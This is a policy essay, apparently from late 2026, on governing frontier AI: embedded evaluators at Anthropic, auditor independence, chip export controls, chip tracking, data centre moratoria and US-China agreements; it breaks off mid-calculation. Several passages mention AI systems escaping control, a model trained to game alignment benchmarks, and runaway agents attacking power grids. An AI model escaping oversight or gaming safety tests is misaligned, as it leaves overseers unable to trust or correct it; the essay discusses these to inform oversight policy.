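The institute ran its GPT-6.2 Astra tests over four days in mid-November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model. It couldn't delay the launch, but it published its findings on 1 December, and the National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations to reassess their defences. OpenAI and the institute agreed on the rating. If the institute had found Critical abilities in a model that OpenAI rated lower, it could have warned ministers or the public, but it would have risked losing early access to the next model.

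### Evaluators inside the company

An institute that first sees a model a week before launch also misses most of its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning a model. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face example supports it well.

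In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to have roughly the same access as an employee. They would watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, talk to staff, check whether the company keeps its commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

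Anthropic announced in October that it had given such access to a team from METR. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators and reports early discussions with Hugging Face.

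Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and drew on about fifteen interviews and data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

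This study shows how hard it is to check even a threshold with a number in it. On Anthropic's capability index, METR put the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. A simple calculation, which assumes that the causes add up, gives AI's effect on the rate of progress:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 at the central estimate

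1 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.44 at the top of the interval

So AI may or may not have doubled the rate of progress by then, and more careful analysis of the same data couldn't have settled the question. The answer matters because Anthropic's few duties to delay a model apply only past its automated-research threshold.

The evaluators' access did show how Anthropic's private judgement differed from its public statement. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)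 agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's published report, which was more reassuring than the private one. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting outsiders read the private report and criticise the public one. The episode suggests that a company's published risk report is a poor substitute for the documents behind it.

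### What evaluators may publish

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But it can remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

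Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up research would work against slowing frontier AI development. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A developer may report good scores on alignment benchmarks only because its training taught the model to do well on them. If evaluators keep their evidence private, other researchers can't find their mistakes and better standards will take longer to develop.

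One compromise would be to let a second evaluator and a government agency read the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality. They could then say publicly whether they agreed with METR, without revealing the evidence to competitors. Bank and drug regulators already see confidential information in much the same way.

### When the audited company pays

METR takes no money from AI companies. It says it relies mostly on donations, including from the UK institute, refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. But the developers give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research.

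In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

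Social ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it disagreed with the company again in November. But neither finding prevented a release. One that did would be a much harder test of METR's independence and Anthropic's tolerance of criticism.

Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. In December 2025, the two companies also announced a joint group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. That business relationship fits badly with Anthropic's own criterion that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate.

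Accenture's size may not be enough to keep it independent of Anthropic. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If all of that went to Accenture, it would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which together also made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen still approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, perhaps because the partners responsible for Enron depended on that client far more than the firm did.

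After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. Companies still pay their own auditors, but managers have less opportunity to reward a lenient one.

Amodei prefers to compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the largest banks. This comparison makes the current arrangement look stronger than it is. An American bank can't choose or dismiss its federal supervisors, who can demand records and order changes. Banks pay for much of this supervision, but the regulator sets the fees.

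Aviation illustrates the risk of relying on a company's own staff to check its products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then gave the FAA more control over who does the work and made it illegal for managers to interfere. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, so it can criticise both the manufacturer and the FAA.

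| Remedy | Where it exists | What it would change for frontier AI | What would remain difficult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A public body sets the fee and chooses the supervisor | Bank supervision | Developers couldn't replace a strict evaluator | The public body would need experts whom developers also want to hire |
| Auditors can't sell other services to the same client | Company audits | Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling services around Claude | The developer would still pay for the evaluation |
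| Independent directors hire the auditor | Company audits | Managers would have less influence | Directors may share the managers' interest in a quick release |
| A separate body investigates accidents | Aviation | Someone without a stake in the original approval would examine incidents | It acts only after something has gone wrong |

The first remedy seems the most valuable, because there are few frontier developers. An evaluator that earned equal fees from five of them would lose a fifth of its income if one left, while a large accounting firm has thousands of clients. A public body could collect a fee from every developer and assign evaluators to them, so that an evaluator would not lose income for reporting a strict finding.

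The FRONTIER Act's licensing system would let the government take a licence away from a careless verifier, which is better than letting evaluators certify themselves, as Anthropic's leaked draft would. But a verifier that depends on a developer for its next contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, which leaves about a year to decide who may perform them and who should choose the auditor.

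## Limiting AI through chips and data centres

Chips are physical objects that governments can count, while algorithms and data, the other main ingredients of a frontier model, fit on a disk and are easy to copy. A customs officer can stop a shipment of chips without knowing anything about AI, whereas evaluators can examine a model only if its developer lets them. So few companies make the best chips that a government can affect developers worldwide by giving orders to a handful of firms.

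### Who makes the chips

| Step | Main companies | Governments with direct authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines that print circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon; Huawei | United States; China |
| Manufacturing | TSMC; Samsung; Intel; SMIC | Taiwan; South Korea; United States; China |
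| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave; Alibaba | The company's home country and the data centre's host country |

The step at the top of the table has the fewest suppliers. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. China can't legally buy them and struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers without them, as Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

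The United States has more authority than the table shows. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, it claims control over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the Commerce Department can restrict a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan. It used the rules against Huawei in 2020, and Taiwan's TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips.

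China has its own chip designers and factories, but they are well behind. Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made around a hundred times as many of them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security, and the company wants tighter controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but Chinese companies' heavy use of foreign chips suggests the shortage is real.

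### Export licences

The United States introduced its main controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Companies need a licence to export controlled chips to China, and the government presumes it will refuse licences for the best ones. The first version covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower connections, which it could sell without a licence. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules to cover those chips too.

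BIS now measures a chip mainly by its "total processing performance", or TPP. This is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200, an older chip that is still useful for training, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, which includes the H200. It now considers each application to sell them to China separately. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets these conditions, among others:

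- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips.
- Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers.
- The exporter must show that the sales won't delay any American orders.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list users from China, Russia and six other places.

The cap does little to limit what a Chinese developer could train. If Nvidia had sold 200,000 H200s in the United States, it could sell 100,000 in China. At 40% of full speed, those chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in most American proposals.

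The change also took effect the day it was published, without public comment, and a later administration could reverse it just as quickly. Congress is therefore considering putting some controls into law. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell series, which is a generation ahead of the H200 (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In July, legislators moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The measures got the last approval they needed from a committee chairman on 3 December (Faisal (2026)). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A senior House Republican released this year's text on 8 December, and the House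 could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia chips could legally rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't consider remote use an export, and it applied this position to rented computing power as well as software, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Biden administration tried to limit the number of chips abroad with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce these rules, and it has now formally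 withdrawn most of them.

The new rule, in force since 19 November, targets rented computing power more directly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to ship, resell or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters, or their parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million.

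The licence requirement applies to the chips, so the government doesn't have to argue that renting them out is an export. This seems a sounder legal basis than the one it used against Fable 5. The requirement is weaker for data centres that already have their chips. Those with large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Operators that want Nvidia's next generation of chips will take that threat seriously, but those satisfied with their current hardware might not.

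A combined TPP of 12 million is about 760 H200s, which is very little by frontier standards. At 16-bit precision and 40% of full speed they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second:

10²⁶ / (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than 10 years

But a developer can do a lot with less than 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's V3, which impressed American researchers at the end of 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which 760 H200s could do in about four months. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from each of several data centres, as long as they aren't linked. It couldn't easily use them for one large training run, but it could use them for experiments or for serving customers, which would free its chips at home for training.

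The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to rent the chips through a local front company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule closes a way around its existing controls. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, an unusual arrangement for an export control.

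### Checking customers and reporting training runs

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate how much compute the customer used, as an inspector would. It usually can't see whether the customer was training a model or running one, but a regulator could ask the customer.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. That September it proposed that developers in the United States regularly report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. This would have made permanent a duty in President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. The department had adopted neither rule by the end of 2025. Identity checks now exist mainly as a condition of other controls. The buyer of an H200 chip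 in China must carry them out, and a data centre in Malaysia must find out who owns its customers to know whether the November rule applies.

Developers already have to report large training runs to the European Commission if they plan to sell the model in the EU. A similar American rule would need to cover developers as well as cloud providers, because Google, Meta and xAI train in their own data centres and have no provider to report them. I think such a rule is the most useful hardware measure the United States still lacks, because it would cost little and any stronger limit would depend on it.

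### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, another of the measures in the defence bill negotiations, would require exporters to find out whether chips have been illegally moved after sale. One method is for the chip to answer a signal. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay gives a maximum distance:

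maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its closest. Network delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from another computer. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, though inspectors would then have a reason to visit. The check also can't detect a Chinese company renting the chip remotely, because it shows where the chip is but not who is using it.

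The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia, which belongs to the association, put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about Foster's account.

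The bill may not lead to location signals, because the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, objects that the inspections needn't be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors arrive. The department would also have up to a year to introduce the requirement. Both problems are fixable, and the department could choose random inspections on its own.

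### Chips that enforce a limit

Researchers have proposed building limits into the chips themselves. Nobody sells an AI chip that uses such limits to enforce an agreement or a law, but some of the parts exist, such as secure areas of a chip that store keys and verify which software is running.

One design is a chip that needs a fresh licence to keep working. A regulator could issue a licence for 10²¹ operations, which would last an H200 about 29 days at 40% of full speed. If the owner broke the rules, the regulator would refuse to renew the licence, and the chip would stop or slow down. A second design limits connections, so that a chip exchanges data quickly with a few hundred neighbours but slowly with any others. Its owner could run models for customers but would find it much harder to train a frontier model. However, developers are learning to train across slow connections, which would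 weaken the limit. A third design has chips keep a signed record of their work, so an inspector can check later whether a large training run took place.

Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining suggests caution about relying on chips that restrict their own use. In 2021, to leave more graphics cards for gamers, it sold cards that detected Ethereum mining and halved their mining speed. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 miners had restored the full speed of most of the others. A limit in the circuitry would be harder to remove than Nvidia's, but a government trying to train a banned model would have far more money and skill than the miners.

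Chips that a regulator can switch off also pose a political problem, because a hostile government or a hacker might be able to switch them off too. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold in China, and Nvidia publicly rejected the idea of building kill switches. Countries may accept chips with kill switches only if several governments have to agree before anyone can disable them.

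| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Export licences for chips | In force since 2022, with many changes |
| Licences for data centres with large Chinese customers | In force since 19 November 2026; existing providers have 90 days |
| A legal ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China | Before Congress, in the defence bill |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | In force as a condition of some licences; a general American rule got no further than a 2024 proposal by the end of 2025 |
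| Reporting of large training runs | In force in the EU for models intended for its market; no general American duty |
| Location checks on exported chips | Before Congress, in the defence bill |
| Chips that enforce a limit | Designs only, though some components exist |

### Land, electricity and moratoria

A data centre needs planning permission and power, so a local council or grid operator can limit its size without regulating AI. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a 100-megawatt site could support 50,000 chips. With chips like the H200, that would be enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. At a 20-megawatt site, the same computation would take most of a year.

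Planning authorities can refuse a project or attach conditions. The city council of Chandler, Arizona, which had restricted data centres after complaints about noise, rejected a large AI data centre in December 2025. A grid operator can delay a connection for years, though a rich company may generate its own power, as xAI did in Memphis with gas turbines. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires large new electricity users to reduce their demand when the grid is close to failing. This is one of the few existing legal powers to cut the supply to a working data centre, but it can be used only to protect the grid.

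Moratoria go further by stopping a whole category of projects. Nearly all moratoria address how data centres affect their surroundings, regardless of what the centres run.

| Measure | Main purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Singapore's pause on new data centres, 2019 to 2022 | Electricity, land and emissions |
| Limits on new connections around Dublin, from 2021 | Electricity supply |
| Dutch limits on very large data centres, from 2022 | Land and electricity |
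| A one-year pause in St. Charles, Missouri, from August 2025 | Water and local opposition to a secretive project |
| New York bill for a three-year pause, introduced in early 2026 | Electricity prices and the environment |
| Maine bill to pause data centres above 20 megawatts, which the governor vetoed in April 2026 | Electricity and the environment |
| Federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026 | AI's effects on jobs and safety, as well as electricity and the environment |

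The federal bill would halt data centre construction until Congress passed safeguards on AI, which makes it closer to a pause on AI development than any of the local measures. Sanders had called for a national moratorium in December 2025 so that democracy could catch up with the technology. I doubt Congress will pass the bill while the president is promoting AI.

How a company can comply with a limit on data centres depends on the limit's purpose. If a council is concerned about water, noise or electricity bills, a developer can recycle its cooling water, install quieter fans or build a solar farm, and then train any model it likes. A moratorium aimed at AI risk would have to count chips and last until someone had shown that the models were safe. It would also have to apply widely, because a project that one county rejects can often move to another.

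Even a national ban on new data centres would leave the existing ones running. A developer with a one-gigawatt site could run about 500,000 chips there and perform 10²⁶ operations in six days. It could also replace its chips with better ones without building anything. A ban would therefore slow the growth of computing power over several years, and hurt new companies more than those that already have large sites. It would also block new data centres for hospitals, banks and ordinary websites unless legislators exempted them.

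### How much the controls have slowed China

Chinese models are slightly behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) to estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the full gap is probably larger.

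It is hard to say how much of the gap the controls explain, since American developers also have more money. The best evidence comes from companies that are about to lose access to chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release brought the same improvement as before and American companies kept their pace, a developer that was three months behind would be nine months behind a year later. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the actual delay may be shorter because the November rule doesn't cut off all access.

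Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One of The Business Times' sources said the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the source blamed part of the existing delay on American companies' better defences against distillation, so chips are only one cause. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes developers under pressure from both chip restrictions and these defences. Data centres in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which suggests that operators expect the government to enforce the rule.

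Smuggling makes up for some of the lost supply. A smuggler typically buys servers through a company in a third country, names a false final customer, then relabels the servers and ships them on. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A company with 140,000 of these chips in one place could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks, but smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips,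 PBS News reported. The November rule will probably make smuggling more profitable, because companies that can no longer rent chips abroad will pay more for them at home.

### One country's limit

Export controls slow China's developers without limiting anyone in the United States. They may slightly speed up the most advanced AI development, because chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American developers. The January rule requires exporters to put American orders first. The controls therefore don't restrict the companies most likely to be first to build a model they could lose control of.

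Anthropic supports chip controls because it thinks that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will release models faster and with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. With tighter controls and less distillation, it believes the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months. This would leave time for a pause that competition now makes difficult. However, a lead only helps if the leading companies use it to be careful. Their closest competitors are mostly one another, so OpenAI would still have to worry about Anthropic and Google even without Chinese competition.

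Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually leave the United States with less influence. Anthropic sees little evidence of this so far, and points out that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. I find this argument convincing for the next few years, when China will still lack the best machines, but much less convincing for the 2030s.

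Better algorithms weaken every limit in this section. Zhipu says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms also takes computing power, so a country with fewer chips will find fewer of them. That disadvantage may preserve the American lead, but it doesn't keep a dangerous capability out of reach. If efficiency kept improving about sixfold a year, a government trying to do that with a cap of 100,000 chips would have to lower the cap to about 2,800 after two years and 460 after three. A company can fit 460 chips into seven racks in an ordinary office building, where inspectors would struggle to find them.

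## Setting limits by international agreement

The United States can restrict China's access to chips without China's consent, but it would need an agreement with China to limit what developers in both countries train. So far, no international agreement has stopped or slowed the training of any model. Governments have agreed to talk, compare tests and warn each other of accidents, while groups outside government have written much more ambitious plans.

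### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have held four large AI summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced a declaration that focused on safety and had 28 signatories, including the United States and China. At Seoul six months later, more than two dozen governments promised to work toward a shared understanding of which risks are severe, and companies made their own commitments. At Paris in February 2025, U.S. Vice President J.D. Vance tried to shift the discussion from safety to opportunity, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration.

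The United States, China, Russia, Iran and the European Union all signed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. MeriTalk describes it as non-binding and reports that more than 80 countries signed, roughly three times as many as at Bletchley. Its emphasis on voluntary measures led by industry probably helps explain why so many governments could accept it.

| Arrangement | What the participants agreed to do | What it leaves out |
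| --- | --- | --- |
| Summit declarations | Discuss risks, cooperate on research and encourage voluntary measures | Any limit on a model |
| UN scientific panel | Publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits | Military AI and specific policy recommendations |
| UN global dialogue | Meet once a year to discuss AI governance | Negotiation of binding rules |
| Network of national AI institutes | Compare testing methods and run joint tests | Any power to demand or block a model |
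| US-China dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Any promise to slow down |
| US-China incident channel | Warn each other of AI incidents | A public definition of an incident |
| US-China understanding on military AI | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | Any way to check |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, somewhat like the scientists who summarise climate research for governments. Several proposals would lift a ban only if scientists agree that a certain kind of AI is safe, and the panel's reports could eventually help to settle whether they do. But the General Assembly told the panel to avoid prescribing policy, so the panel couldn't impose or lift a ban itself.

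The United States is unlikely to let a UN body do so either. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the country rejected centralised control of AI by international organisations. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

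The national institutes do more technical work. Ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and South Korea, launched their network in November 2024. They have run joint tests to find out why two laboratories can get different scores from the same model. Countries would need to know this to base an agreement on capability. China isn't a member. The institutes also depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, and White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute for testing.

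### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' descriptions of the deal, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) does not specify what counts as an incident. At the same meeting, the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

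The channel could be useful even though it doesn't limit AI development. If a Chinese company lost control of a group of AI agents and they started breaking into American power companies, American officials might take this for an attack by the Chinese army. A quick message from Beijing, with technical details to help defenders shut the agents down, could prevent retaliation that neither side wanted.

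Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government also can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. Congress has passed no law requiring developers to report a loss of control to federal officials, so they might learn of the next escape from a company blog post, as the EU did in July. The 72-hour reporting duty in the FRONTIER Act would therefore help the channel work, though 72 hours is a long time to wait if AI agents are attacking another country's power grid.

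Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen nine days later, he announced that they had agreed never to let AI launch a major military operation without human involvement. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

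Beijing's account was vaguer. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Bessent may still have been right, but it would be hard to hold a government to a promise that its own summary leaves out.

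AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent also insisted competition would not affect the military agreement. Both armies can keep a person in charge of major decisions and still build the best AI they can, whereas a limit on training would constrain them much more.

### Proposals for a limit

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². A run the size of the one that produced GPT-3 in 2020 would be monitored, and one the size of DeepSeek-V3's, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would be banned. The draft would in effect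 halt the development of frontier models.

The draft would also move nearly all AI chips into monitored sites. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips anywhere else. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary companies. At 40% of full speed, they perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the banned amount of training would take them:

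10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 5 years

If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, though, the same chips could match that model in ten months using methods from a year later, and in about 50 days using methods from two years later. This is presumably one reason the draft restricts research that would make the agreement harder to verify. That restriction is also the most troubling part of the plan. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's work, but they would have to judge what scientists are studying, and perhaps what they may publish, to enforce a ban on research.

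*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, instead proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could lower the compute limit as algorithms became more efficient. Countries that joined would get technical help, while members' export controls would keep the best chips from countries that didn't. A falling limit interferes less with research, but it would cover more organisations every year.

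The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence is much shorter than either plan and gives diplomats no text to negotiate. It did show that a ban had support in both China and the United States. Its signatories included Chinese scientists, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, as well as Western researchers and American politicians from both parties.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, takes a more cautious approach. Its 2026 report on automated AI research recommends that governments decide in advance which research activities would be too risky, and at what point companies should move chips and staff from those activities to safety research, defences or useful products. The report doesn't recommend slowing down now, and AI could still improve much faster than today under its plan. Most of its 23 recommendations, such as getting better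 information about what companies are doing, would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be fairly harmless.

Amodei's plan to coordinate with authoritarian governments while keeping export controls is the least specific. He adds that governments should take the difficulty of verification seriously.

| | MIRI's draft | October 2025 statement | IFP's report | Amodei's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
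| What does it limit? | Training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | Development of superintelligence | The riskiest automated AI research | The pace of frontier development |
| At what value? | 10²⁴ operations; 16 H100s outside monitored sites | None given | Thresholds that US officials would draft with outside advice | None given for the international step |
| Who decides? | An international technical body | Not specified | Each government, ideally with shared guidelines | Governments |
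| How does anyone check? | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Not specified | Intelligence agencies at first, then new technology | Evaluators inside companies; no method for China |
| What follows a breach? | Sanctions, visa bans and export controls | Not specified | Not specified between countries | Not specified |
| How does it end? | No fixed date | Scientific consensus and public support | When the risks are under control | Not specified |

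Only MIRI's draft is close to something governments could negotiate clause by clause, and it is also the one they are least likely to accept. IFP's plan is easier to start because it doesn't require anyone to agree on a threshold yet. Governments may therefore still be discussing the threshold when a company reaches it.

### Checking a cap on training

Suppose two states agree that nobody in either country will train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. State A keeps the agreement. State B secretly wants to train a model with 10²⁶, using 30,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and run at 40% of it:

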